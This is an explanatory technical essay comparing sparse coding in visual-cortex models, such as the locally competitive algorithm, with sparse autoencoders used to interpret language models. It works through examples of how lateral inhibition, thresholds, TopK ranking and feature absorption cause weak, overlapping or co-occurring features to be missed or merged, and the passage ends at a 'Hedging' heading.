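# What competition between neurons reveals about biases in sparse feature dictionaries for language models

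## What sparse dictionaries and competing neurons have in common

Sparse coding describes data using a few elements from a large set. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s as a theory of the visual cortex, in which neurons compete to account for an image and only a few stay active. Since 2023, language model researchers have used a method derived from it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name. Sparse coding in the cortical theory and the SAE address the same mathematical problem in different ways, so errors that stem from the problem itself should appear in both, while errors that stem from the SAE's way of solving it should appear only in the SAE.

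### The sparse coding problem

Take a signal x, a list of numbers such as the brightness values in a small patch of an image. A dictionary Φ is a set of directions in the same space, each of length one, and a single direction is an atom. The task is to find coefficients a such that

x ≈ Φa, with few non-zero entries in a.

The usual formulation minimises

‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how strongly. Inference finds a for one signal while the dictionary stays fixed, and learning adjusts the dictionary over many signals.

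*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) applied an objective of this kind to ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms from random starting values on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, over about 400,000 presentations. Most atoms became small tilted stripes, each confined to one place and one scale, like the patterns that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The match was approximate, since the atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and the cells about 1.5. The objective has no term for edges or orientation, so the experiment showed that sparseness and faithful reconstruction are enough to produce such patterns, but not whether the cortex performs this computation.

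### Overlap and explaining away

An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the signal has dimensions, so its atoms cannot all be perpendicular. The inner product g of two atoms measures how much they overlap. Many codes can rebuild the same signal, and the penalty determines which one is used. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. A sparse code uses only the atoms that a given image requires, so a unit's response is no longer a simple linear function of the image. They offered this as a possible explanation for weak nonlinearities in real cortical cells.

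*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the decision with a wet lawn. Rain or a sprinkler could have wet the lawn. A wet roof is evidence of rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, although the roof has no direct bearing on the sprinkler. Believing less in one cause because another already accounts for the evidence is called explaining away.

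Adding a third cause turns the example into a sparse coding problem. Suppose two gauges measure the wetness of the lawn and the roof. A sprinkler wets only the lawn, a leaking tank wets only the roof, and rain wets both equally. These causes correspond to three atoms in two dimensions: (1, 0) for the sprinkler, (0, 1) for the tank and (0.71, 0.71) for rain. Rain's overlap with each of the others is g = 0.71. If both gauges read 0.71, rain at strength 1 explains the readings exactly, and so do the sprinkler and the tank together at 0.71 each. The penalty is λ for rain and 1.41λ for the pair, so sparse coding returns rain.

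A circuit of neurons can reach this answer if each atom has its own unit and the units inhibit one another. Each unit starts from the projection of the signal onto its atom, which mixes the feature's own activity with interference from the rest:

projection onto atom i = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼ aⱼ.

On the rainy day the sprinkler unit receives 0.71 although the sprinkler is off. The dynamics that Olshausen and Field gave in 1996 correct for this. With scaling constants left out, they are

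daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aⱼ − λS′(aᵢ),

where bᵢ is the projection and S′ is the slope of the sparseness penalty. The middle term contains the lateral inhibition: an active unit suppresses another in proportion to their overlap. Rain at strength 1 sends the sprinkler unit an inhibition of 0.71, which cancels its input.

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a later circuit model, adds a threshold to each unit. In *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, Paiton (2019) cautions that this network lacks much of the anatomical structure of real brains.

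### Language models and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector called an activation for each token. In Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, this vector has 2,304 entries. Researchers treat a feature, a property the model represents, as a direction in activation space, and an activation as the sum of the features present.

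A network can store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important. When they were sparse, it stored more of them, at angles that were not perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Sparse features interfere less because they are seldom active together. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) also connects superposition to coding in biological brains.

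There is evidence of superposition in full-size models too. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output layers of four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, and found overlapping vectors for far more tokens than there are dimensions. They treated each token as a feature, so the measurement provides little evidence about abstract features in the middle layers. They also cite a geometric bound showing that when vectors far outnumber the m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m, or 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B. This minimum is low, but in their toy model the less frequent features overlapped more than the frequent ones.

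An SAE is a small network that analysts train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code a, and its decoder turns the code into an approximation x̂:

a = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d a + b_d

Here σ is a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of a is a latent, and each column of W_d is an atom. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE training minimises the same sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty as sparse coding. The dictionaries are large. Those that Vafaii and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 to 524,288 latents, or between 7 and 228 atoms per dimension.

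Later versions differ mainly in how they set latents to zero. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs get more latents than others, and after training a fixed threshold can replace the ranking. A JumpReLU latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, then takes its full value. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation on its own. In all of them, L0 is the number of latents active on one input.

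Many latents have a recognisable meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list one that responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. They also review evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts the researcher had named beforehand, and they argue that SAEs are better used to discover concepts nobody had listed. Systematic omissions matter most in that use, because a researcher without a list has no way to notice that a feature never appeared.

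Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscience and interpretability research also use sparse coding for different purposes. Neuroscience usually treats neurons as the sparse code of their input, while interpretability research treats the activity of a model's neurons as the signal and looks for a sparse code behind it. The competing units of an SAE are therefore part of the research tool rather than the model, and the model may still use a feature that loses the competition in the SAE.

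### One pass against repeated inhibition

A circuit with lateral inhibition settles on its code over many steps, and each unit's value depends on which others are active. A standard SAE computes each latent in one pass, from a single weighted sum of the input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the optimisation happens once, during training, rather than separately for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The SAE reaches the best sparse code only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

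The encoder's weights can differ from the atoms, so the sprinkler latent can compute lawn minus roof, which is zero for rain at any strength. No choice of weights works for the rain latent, which must stay at zero when only the lawn is wet, however wet, and when only the roof is. With a ReLU, the first condition rules out a positive bias or a positive weight on the lawn gauge, and the second rules out a positive weight on the roof gauge. A latent that meets both conditions therefore never responds to rain. The circuit avoids this problem because when only the sprinkler runs, the sprinkler unit receives the larger input and suppresses the rain unit.

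O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that at least two features can be active at once, and that the activation has fewer dimensions than there are features but enough for exact recovery to be possible. An encoder of this form must fall short of the best sparse code, because its weighted sums span no more dimensions than the activation has. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for noisy data with on-off features. If an atom overlaps another but isn't parallel to it, no function of one weighted sum gives the exact probability that its feature is present. This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, gated SAEs that share weights between their two parts, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. Neither theorem determines how large the error is in a real language model, and it could be small.

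The second result doesn't cover TopK, because whether a latent fires depends on all the others. But ranking is a cruder form of competition than subtraction. If the encoder's weights equal the atoms, the rainy day gives a value of 1 for rain and 0.71 for each of the other two. With k = 2, a second latent fires even though rain already accounts for the whole input.

The training loss also makes latents compete. When two latents account for the same part of an activation, the reconstruction overshoots and gradient descent weakens one of them. This correction changes the weights to fit the average input, whereas lateral inhibition adjusts to each input separately.

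### Too much pressure and too little inhibition

Pressure to use few latents causes errors even in an ideal solver. For one atom and a signal of strength s, the objective (s − a)² + λa is smallest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 comes out as 0. The pressure can also favour a wrong explanation. Even if the sprinkler and the tank really did wet the lawn and roof equally, the sparsest code would still be rain. During learning, the same pressure encourages absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does.

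Too little inhibition causes false alarms, because a latent fires on evidence that another latent already covers. A higher threshold removes the false alarms but also weak real signals. For example, a sprinkler latent whose weights equal its atom needs a threshold of at least 0.71 to avoid firing on the rainy day. At that threshold, it misses a real sprinkler at strength 0.5 when the roof is dry.

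So the absence of a weak feature isn't enough to tell whether poor inhibition or the penalty caused it. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver while keeping the penalty separates the two causes only imperfectly, because the dictionary was learned with the old encoder. Errors from poor inhibition should shrink, and errors from the penalty should remain. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which iterative inference on a trained SAE's dictionary failed to close the gap in feature recovery because the learned atoms were at fault.

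Some failures, such as hedging, fit neither description. In hedging, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. This can happen simply because the dictionary is too small.

### Five kinds of signal

Competition could harm a feature for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. The examples below are illustrations, and whether a particular model stores them this way would have to be tested.

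| Signal | Definition | Example in language |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small amplitude when present | A trace of irony in an otherwise plain review |
| Rare | Seldom present | The name of a little-known researcher |
| Overlapping | Direction close to that of another feature | Spanish text and Portuguese text |
| Co-occurring | Present together with another feature more often than chance | Legal vocabulary and numbered clauses |
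| Context-dependent | Presence at a token depends on the surrounding words | "Apple" as a fruit beside "orange", as a company beside "Android" |

A feature's weakness matters when the penalty is applied to a single input, while its rarity matters during learning. Elhage and colleagues suppose that a model uses its knowledge of a minor public figure on fewer than one token in a million. That feature may still be strong when it is active, so the penalty on a single input has no special effect on it. Its rarity makes it harder to learn because, as Vafaii and colleagues show, the average training signal for an isolated atom is proportional to how often its feature is active. A slightly formal tone, by contrast, may be present in half of all sentences but very weak in each.

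Features with overlapping directions don't necessarily occur together. Spanish and Portuguese may have similar directions but seldom appear on the same page, while legal vocabulary and numbered clauses may have perpendicular directions but constantly appear together. In the 1996 equations, inhibition depends only on overlap. The penalty, however, corresponds to a prior belief that the coefficients are statistically independent, as Olshausen and Field noted, and co-occurring features violate that assumption.

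According to Peng and colleagues, analysts train SAEs on the representations of individual tokens. This raises a different difficulty, because the surrounding words can influence a token's code only through what the model has already encoded in that token's activation.

### No known ground truth

Neither field has a list of the true features. Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with the measured responses of cells, but those measurements do not show which properties of a scene the cortex represents. Elhage and colleagues say that no ground truth exists for the features of real language models.

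Researchers use proxies to judge whether a latent matches a true feature. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses interpretability, assuming that a true feature makes more sense to people than a mixture of several. It also shows that this proxy can fail because human judgments of similarity change with context. Asked for the odd one out among apple, orange and android, a person thinking of fruit picks android, while a person thinking of operating systems picks orange. A latent's interpretability score can therefore change with context too.

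Synthetic data avoids the problem because the experimenter decides which features exist. In 1996, Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images made of sparse pixels, gratings and overlapping striped patches, and it recovered the components. In the pixel images, each component switched on independently of the others, which matches the assumption behind the sparseness penalty, but features in language are rarely independent.

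## Theory: which signals lose when units inhibit one another

A sparse code can miss a feature because the dictionary has no atom for it, or because inference leaves its atom inactive. We can study inference alone by assuming a perfect dictionary, in which every feature has one atom pointing in exactly the right direction. If the code still misses a feature, the cause must be how the units compete.

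### How the locally competitive algorithm works

Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed the LCA in 2008. Each atom has one unit. The unit has an internal potential uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aᵢ, comparable to its firing rate. The outputs form the code. While the input x stays constant, each potential changes according to

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼ aⱼ,

where τ sets the speed. The drive, b = Φᵀx, and the inhibition have the same form as in Olshausen and Field's 1996 equations. The leak, −uᵢ, pulls the potential towards zero, so an isolated unit settles where its potential equals its drive. The output stays at zero until the potential exceeds a threshold λ.

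The overlap between two units is symmetric, but their inhibition of each other is not, because it also depends on the output of the unit that sends it, and a silent unit sends none. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, point out that the active units therefore evolve as if the silent ones did not exist, while still influencing them. They also note that the connections can be excitatory, which happens when the overlap is negative.

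The circuit descends an energy

E = ½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σᵢ C(aᵢ),

where C is the cost of activity. (The factor of one half is conventional for the LCA. It makes λ = 0.4 here as strong as λ = 0.8 in the formula without it.) Each potential moves in proportion to −∂E/∂aᵢ, and a unit's output never falls when its potential rises. It follows that

dE/dt = −τ Σᵢ T′(uᵢ)(duᵢ/dt)² ≤ 0,

where T is the function that turns a potential into an output. A falling energy does not guarantee that the circuit ever settles. Balavoine and colleagues proved that it does for a broad class of continuous thresholds, provided the energy's minima are isolated, and that units cross the threshold only a finite number of times on the way.

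This circuit resembles visual cortex in its behaviour more than in its wiring. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, used it to reproduce many of the ways surrounding stimuli change a simple cell's response. But its units inhibit one another directly, whereas the cortex has separate inhibitory cells. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* notes that researchers have rarely included such cells in sparse coding networks.

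### Soft and hard thresholds

The shape of the threshold determines the cost of activity. For an active unit, the two are linked by

λ C′(a) = u − a.

When the potential u exceeds λ, a soft threshold outputs a = u − λ. The difference u − a is then always λ, so C′ = 1 and the penalty grows in proportion to the output, giving the usual Σ|aᵢ|. A hard threshold outputs the whole potential once it exceeds λ. The difference is then zero, so the penalty is a fixed amount for each active unit, whatever its output. Leaving out a single feature of strength s adds ½s² to the reconstruction error, and the unit switches on at s = λ, so the fixed penalty is ½λ².

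SAEs use both shapes. A ReLU latent with a negative bias has a soft threshold, and a JumpReLU latent has a hard one.

### A weak feature beside a strong one

Suppose an activation contains a strong feature of strength s₁ and a weak one of strength s₂, and their atoms overlap by g. The drives are

b₁ = s₁ + g s₂ and b₂ = g s₁ + s₂.

With a soft threshold and both units active, the circuit comes to rest when

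a₁ + g a₂ = s₁ + g s₂ − λ
g a₁ + a₂ = g s₁ + s₂ − λ.

The solution is a₁ = s₁ − λ/(1+g) and a₂ = s₂ − λ/(1+g). Inhibition removes the interference completely, leaving only shrinkage, which is equal for both features. The weak unit is silent when s₂ ≤ λ/(1+g).

With g = 0.6, λ = 0.4 and s₁ = 1, a weak feature on its own needs a strength above 0.4 to be detected. Beside the strong feature, it needs a strength above only 0.25. Positive overlap with a strong neighbour therefore makes the weak feature easier to detect, contrary to what the word "competition" suggests.

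The strong unit's shrinkage explains this result. While only the strong unit is active, the weak unit's potential settles at

u₂ = (1 − g²)s₂ + gλ.

The factor 1 − g² reflects a real loss of the weak feature's signal. Because the strong atom can account for part of the weak feature, the strong unit's output rises by g s₂, which increases its inhibition of the weak unit by g² s₂. But the strong unit's output is also λ below its input, which makes its inhibition too small by gλ. For a weak feature of strength 0.25, the weak unit's potential is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, exactly the threshold.

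When the weak feature has strength 0.3, the drives are 1.18 for the strong unit and 0.9 for the weak one. Both potentials rise from zero, and at first neither unit has any output. The strong unit crosses the threshold after about 0.4τ and the weak one after about 0.6τ, while the strong unit's output is still low. The weak unit's output climbs to about 0.18, then falls to 0.05 as the inhibition grows. The final code is 0.75 and 0.05, for true strengths of 1 and 0.3. A reader of this code would correctly conclude that the weak feature is present but would underestimate its strength by a factor of six.

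The lower cutoff reduces the margin against noise. When only the strong feature is present, the weak feature's unit settles at gλ = 0.24, so a disturbance of 0.16 in its input is enough to make it fire. Without the strong feature, the disturbance would have to reach 0.4.

Refitting the coefficients can undo the shrinkage. *Iterative Thresholding Pursuit with Continuation for ℓ₁₋₂-Regularized Sparse Recovery* (2026) does this for a related penalty, using thresholding to choose the active atoms and then least squares to recompute their strengths. For the code above, the refit gives exactly 1 and 0.3. But it can't restore a feature that the threshold removed. If the weak feature had a strength of 0.2, its unit would be inactive and the refit would give the strong one a strength of 1.12, which includes part of the missing feature. The method also includes a safeguard, because refitting can be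 unstable when the chosen set of atoms is wrong.

### With a hard threshold, history matters

A hard threshold causes no shrinkage. If both units are active, they settle at exactly s₁ and s₂, and they can stay active as long as both strengths exceed λ. But if only the strong unit is active, it cancels all of its interference with the weak unit, whose potential is then (1 − g²)s₂, without the extra gλ. The weak unit therefore stays silent if s₂ ≤ λ/(1 − g²).

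With the same numbers, these two conditions overlap for a weak feature between 0.4 and 0.625. In this range, the circuit can settle with both units active or with only the strong one active, depending on its starting state. For example, when s₂ = 0.55 and both features appear at once, both units cross the threshold before inhibition has built up, and the circuit represents both correctly. If the strong feature appears first and the circuit settles on it, the weak unit's potential never rises above 0.37 after the weak feature arrives, so that unit stays inactive.

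The better outcome is the one with lower energy. Each active unit adds ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, so the code with both units active has an energy of 0.16 and no reconstruction error. The code with only the strong unit active has an energy of 0.08 plus an error of 0.097, or about 0.18 in total. The circuit that received the strong feature first is therefore stuck in the worse state. When s₂ is below 0.5, the code that leaves out the weak feature has the lower energy, even though the feature is present.

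Paiton describes the same behaviour in a large network, an LCA with a hard threshold and a dictionary trained on small photographs. After the network first settled on a code, random noise was repeatedly added to its outputs, and each time it settled on a different set of active units. The number of active units tended to fall over successive rounds, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. A classifier became more accurate when given the average of more of these codes, so the codes contained different information about the image. The convergence proof by Balavoine and colleagues doesn't cover this network, because the output of a hard threshold jumps from zero to λ.

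### Opposed features hide one another

Atoms can also point partly in opposite directions, which is common when there are more atoms than dimensions. For example, each of five directions spaced evenly around a plane has an overlap of 0.31 with its two nearest neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

With g = −0.6, the soft cutoff λ/(1+g) rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Suppose the strong feature has strength 1 and the weak one has strength 0.5, enough to register if it were alone. The two partly cancel in the input, so the drives are only 0.7 and −0.1. The strong unit settles at an output of 0.3, less than a third of its feature's true strength. It excites the weak unit by 0.18, which raises that unit's potential to only 0.08, far below the threshold, so the code omits the weak feature.

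The hard threshold's limits depend on the overlap only through g², so they are the same for both signs, but the path to them differs. At s₂ = 0.55 and g = −0.6, the weak unit's drive is negative whenever both features are present, so the unit ends up silent whether the features appear together or either one appears first.

| Strength a weak feature must exceed (λ = 0.4, s₁ = 1) | Alone | Beside a strong feature, g = 0.6 | Beside a strong feature, g = −0.6 |
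|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Hard threshold | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.625, depending on the starting state | 0.4 to 0.625, depending on the starting state |

So whether a weak feature survives depends on the sign of the overlap, the shape of the threshold and, for a hard threshold, the order of events. Divisive normalization, a different account of suppression in cortex, scales down a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours and need not depend on overlap in this way.

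### Several strong features can create a false one

Leftover interference helps a weak feature when one strong neighbour is active, but two strong neighbours can leave enough interference to activate a unit whose feature is absent. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present at strength 1, and a third atom, whose feature is absent, overlaps each of them by 0.6. If the third unit were inactive, a soft threshold of 0.4 would leave 0.4 of each present feature unexplained. The third unit would then receive 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from each, and the total of 0.48 would exceed its threshold. The circuit settles at activations of 0.43 for each present feature and 0.29 for the absent one.

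More inhibition would not prevent this false alarm, because the code is already the exact minimum of the energy. One atom that covers part of both features incurs a smaller penalty than two atoms at full strength. This is a milder form of the error in the earlier weather example, where the sparsest code indicated rain when the actual causes were a sprinkler and a leaking tank.

With a hard threshold and units that start inactive, the circuit finds the right answer here, because the two real features account for all of the input once their units are fully active. But the circuit can also settle into a state where only the third unit is active, at an output of 1.2, which holds each real unit at a potential of 0.28, below the threshold. This state represents the input with one absent feature instead of the two real ones, and its energy is 0.36 instead of 0.16.

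Such crowding should increase with dictionary size. Paiton trained LCA dictionaries with two, three and four times as many atoms as pixels, and the angle between each atom and its nearest neighbour shrank with each increase. The SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have even more atoms per dimension.

### Ranking without inhibition

On the rainy day, TopK's ranking switched on a superfluous latent. It can also push out a real feature. Consider an untrained encoder whose weights equal the atoms, and the input

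x = φ₁ + 0.5φ₃.

The atom φ₂ overlaps φ₁ by 0.6, and φ₃ is perpendicular to both. Features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent. The drives are 1 for φ₁, 0.6 for φ₂ and 0.5 for φ₃. With k = 2, TopK keeps φ₁ and φ₂, so the absent feature 2 displaces feature 3.

The LCA gets this input right. With a soft threshold of 0.4, the first unit's output settles at 0.6 and inhibits the second unit by 0.36. This leaves the second unit at 0.24, below the threshold, so it stays silent. The third unit receives no inhibition, and its output settles at 0.1. With a hard threshold, the outputs are exactly 1, 0 and 0.5.

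TopK's mistake also makes the reconstruction worse. Its code gives φ₁ + 0.6φ₂, with a squared error of 0.61. Keeping φ₁ alone would have given an error of 0.25, and the best code with two atoms has no error. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* uses the term "amortisation gap" for the difference between the loss of the encoder's code and the loss of the best code.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) gives the general reason. If z is the true code, the encoder ranks the entries of z + Hz, where H contains the overlaps between different atoms. When the atoms are perpendicular, H is zero and one pass finds the right set. For other cases, the paper describes an iterative procedure that alternates between choosing k atoms and refitting them by least squares. In the example above, the first pass picks φ₁ and φ₂, and the refit gives them coefficients of 1 and 0. What remains of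 the input is 0.5φ₃, so the second pass corrects the error by picking φ₁ and φ₃.

The example depends on a strong feature and a weaker one being present together. If φ₃ had also had strength 1, its drive would have exceeded the interference and TopK would have chosen correctly. More generally, *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) proves that for dictionaries with small overlaps, comparing each projection with one fixed cutoff finds the right atoms with high probability, without iteration, as long as the non-zero coefficients do not vary widely in size. The proof does not cover a weak feature among strong ones.

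Small overlaps can still add up in that case. Suppose 16,384 atoms point in random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, and 100 features are active at strength 1. A typical overlap between atoms is 0.02, so each absent latent receives the sum of 100 small contributions of either sign, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Roughly 130 absent latents would receive more than 0.5, so an additional feature active at strength 0.5 could easily fail to rank among the top 101. A soft-threshold LCA with λ = 0.4 would cancel most of the interference, reducing the standard deviation to about 0.08, and almost no absent latent would reach the threshold. Real dictionaries don't have random atoms, and training changes the encoder, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the problem.

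Training could remove the error in the three-atom example because, in three dimensions, the encoder weights for φ₂ can be perpendicular to both φ₁ and φ₃. The second latent would then ignore the other two features. With more atoms than dimensions, no encoder can do this for every latent.

### Why one weighted sum is not enough

The proof by Vafaii and colleagues shows why no function of one weighted sum can give the exact probability of an overlapping feature. Their model assumes independent on-off features and Gaussian noise. An atom's length represents the strength of its feature, so atoms need not have length one.

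With two atoms, the log-odds that feature 1 is on are

ℓ₁ + log[(1 + e^(ℓ₂ − w)) / (1 + e^(ℓ₂))].

Here ℓ₁ is the evidence for feature 1 when feature 2 is off, ℓ₂ is the evidence for feature 2 when feature 1 is off, and w = φ₁·φ₂. Both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are simple weighted sums of the input. The second term represents explaining away. To see its effect, ask which small change in the input would raise the log-odds fastest. The answer is the direction

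φ₁ − hφ₂, with h = σ(ℓ₂) − σ(ℓ₂ − w),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The number h is the amount by which belief in feature 2 would fall if feature 1 were known to be on. It depends on the input, so the direction does too.

A latent that computes f(w₁·x + b) cannot reproduce this change. Moving x perpendicular to the weights w₁ doesn't change the output, so the direction of fastest increase always lies along w₁, whatever the function f. If φ₁ and φ₂ are neither perpendicular nor parallel, the latent must be wrong for some inputs.

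Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the result with rain and a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 0.1. Rain adds 2 to the lawn gauge and 3 to the roof gauge, the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn gauge only, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. When the roof is dry or wet enough to leave no doubt about rain, h is close to zero, and belief in the sprinkler depends on the lawn gauge alone. Where rain is most in doubt, h reaches 0.72. Belief in the sprinkler then increases fastest in the direction (2, 0) − 0.72 × (2, 3), or about (0.56, −2.16), so the roof gauge affects it almost four times as much as the lawn gauge, and in the opposite direction.

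They then compared the exact probabilities with the best single-projection encoder they could find numerically and with BeFOND, their iterative model, in which units suppress one another in proportion to their overlap. The lawn gauge always read 2, while the roof gauge read either 1.5, halfway between dry and wet, or 3.

| Probability that the sprinkler is on | Roof halfway | Roof wet |
|---|---|---|
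| Exact | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| BeFOND, after settling | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best single-projection encoder | 0.139 | 0.064 |

With the roof halfway, rain and the sprinkler are equally likely. BeFOND gives them equal probabilities, both too low, while the encoder gives rain 0.218 and the sprinkler 0.139. When the roof is wet, the encoder lowers the sprinkler's probability too little. Averaged over all inputs, the encoder diverges from the exact answer by 0.0216 nats and BeFOND by 0.0085. Inhibition reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because BeFOND represents each cause by a separate probability and cannot represent that exactly one of the two is probably on.

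For larger dictionaries, the proof uses inputs so extreme that every other feature is certainly on or certainly off. The best direction for latent i is then φᵢ, so its weights would have to lie along φᵢ. But on other inputs, it is uncertain whether an overlapping atom is active, and this tilts the best direction away from φᵢ. The argument applies to every atom except those perpendicular to all atoms not parallel to them. If no two atoms are parallel and there are more than M atoms in M dimensions, at most M − 1 can be exceptions, or 2,303 of the 16,384 in the smallest Gemma-2-2B dictionary.

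The theorem does not apply to TopK, because its ranking involves every latent, but TopK can still be inaccurate. In the three-atom example, it set the smallest input to zero and left the interference in φ₂'s input.

Vafaii and colleagues also prove that iterative inhibition comes closer to the exact probabilities, on average, than any single-projection encoder can. The guarantee requires the correct prior probabilities and, for atoms of equal length, holds when that length is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. For stronger features, the iteration can have several resting states, one for each competing explanation, much like an LCA with a hard threshold.

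## Theory: which features a dictionary merges or fails to learn

Learning adjusts a dictionary's atoms to lower the average value of the sparse coding objective over many signals. If a wrong atom gives a lower average than the right one, learning favors the wrong atom, however good the solver is.

### A summed penalty assumes independence

The sparse coding objective has a probabilistic interpretation. If a signal equals Φa plus Gaussian noise, and codes have a prior probability p(a), the most probable code minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of −log p(a). Garrigues and Olshausen (2008), in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*, give the prior that corresponds to a summed penalty:

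p(a) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−λS(aᵢ)).

The penalty λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ) is, up to an additive constant, the negative logarithm of a prior probability that is a product of one factor per latent. A joint probability factors this way only when the variables are independent, so adding up one penalty per latent amounts to assuming that each latent is active independently of the rest.

Features in a hierarchy violate this assumption. Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", is present on a quarter of inputs. A child feature, the word "short", is present on a fifth of those and never without the parent. The parent is then present alone with probability 0.20, and both are present with probability 0.05. Under independence, both would be present with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. An efficient code based on that assumption would use 6.3 bits for the pair, while one based on the real frequency would use 4.3. The extra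 2 bits encode the parent, which the child's presence already guarantees.

The usual penalty λ Σᵢ |aᵢ| has the same problem. Two latents at strength 1 add 2λ to the penalty whether their features always appear together or have never appeared together before. This amount is unavoidable when the atoms are fixed, but learning can reduce it by changing the atoms.

### Absorption

Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, so that overlap plays no part, and let both have strength 1. With one atom for each feature, the average number of active latents is

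0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30.

Replacing the child's atom with a merged atom along f₁ + f₂ lets a single latent represent the two features together, and the average falls to 0.25. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

| Input | Probability | Active latents with true atoms | Active latents with a merged atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | None | None |
| Parent alone | 0.20 | Parent | Parent |
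| Parent and child | 0.05 | Parent, child | Merged |

The L1 penalty Σ|aᵢ| falls by less. The vector f₁ + f₂ has length 1.41, so a unit-length atom needs a coefficient of 1.41 to reproduce it. The average penalty, leaving out λ, falls from 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an SAE can reach this state gradually. They give the parent latent the encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and the child latent the atom f₂ + δf₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the parent latent outputs 1 − δ and the child latent outputs 1, so the reconstruction is

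(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

for every δ. Meanwhile, the summed activity, 0.05(2 − δ) + 0.20, falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. Their proof doesn't rescale the atoms to length one, but with rescaling the penalty still falls at every step, to 0.27. Gradient descent therefore meets no barrier on the way.

The parent latent now misses a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature. An analyst who looks only at the inputs where it fires would not notice this, since those inputs all start with S.

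Better inhibition does not prevent absorption. The merged atom overlaps the parent's atom by 0.71, although the original features did not overlap. In an LCA with a hard threshold, the merged unit has an output of 1.41 when both features are present, so it inhibits the parent unit by 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which exactly cancels the parent unit's drive. With a soft threshold of 0.4, the average energy after settling is 0.096 for the true atoms and 0.088 for the dictionary with the merged atom, so an ideal solver would also favour absorption. Absorption is therefore one of the errors that come from the pressure to use few features.

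Merging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. If the child sometimes appears alone, the merged atom reconstructs it badly, but with λ = 0.4, full merging still gives a lower energy than the true atoms if the parent accompanies the child more than 46% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the threshold is 89%. Partial merging can lower the energy even below these thresholds, because a small tilt of the child's atom reduces the energy in proportion to the tilt, while the error on a lone child grows with the square of the tilt. Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption in a toy SAE when the child appeared alone 5% of the time.

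TopK has no penalty to reduce, but merging frees one of the k latents for another feature. Wider dictionaries make absorption worse because they have latents for more child features. With five children at probability 0.05 each, never two at once, every occurrence of the parent would come with a child. The true code would use 0.50 latents on average, while the merged code would use 0.25 and never activate the parent latent.

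### Hedging

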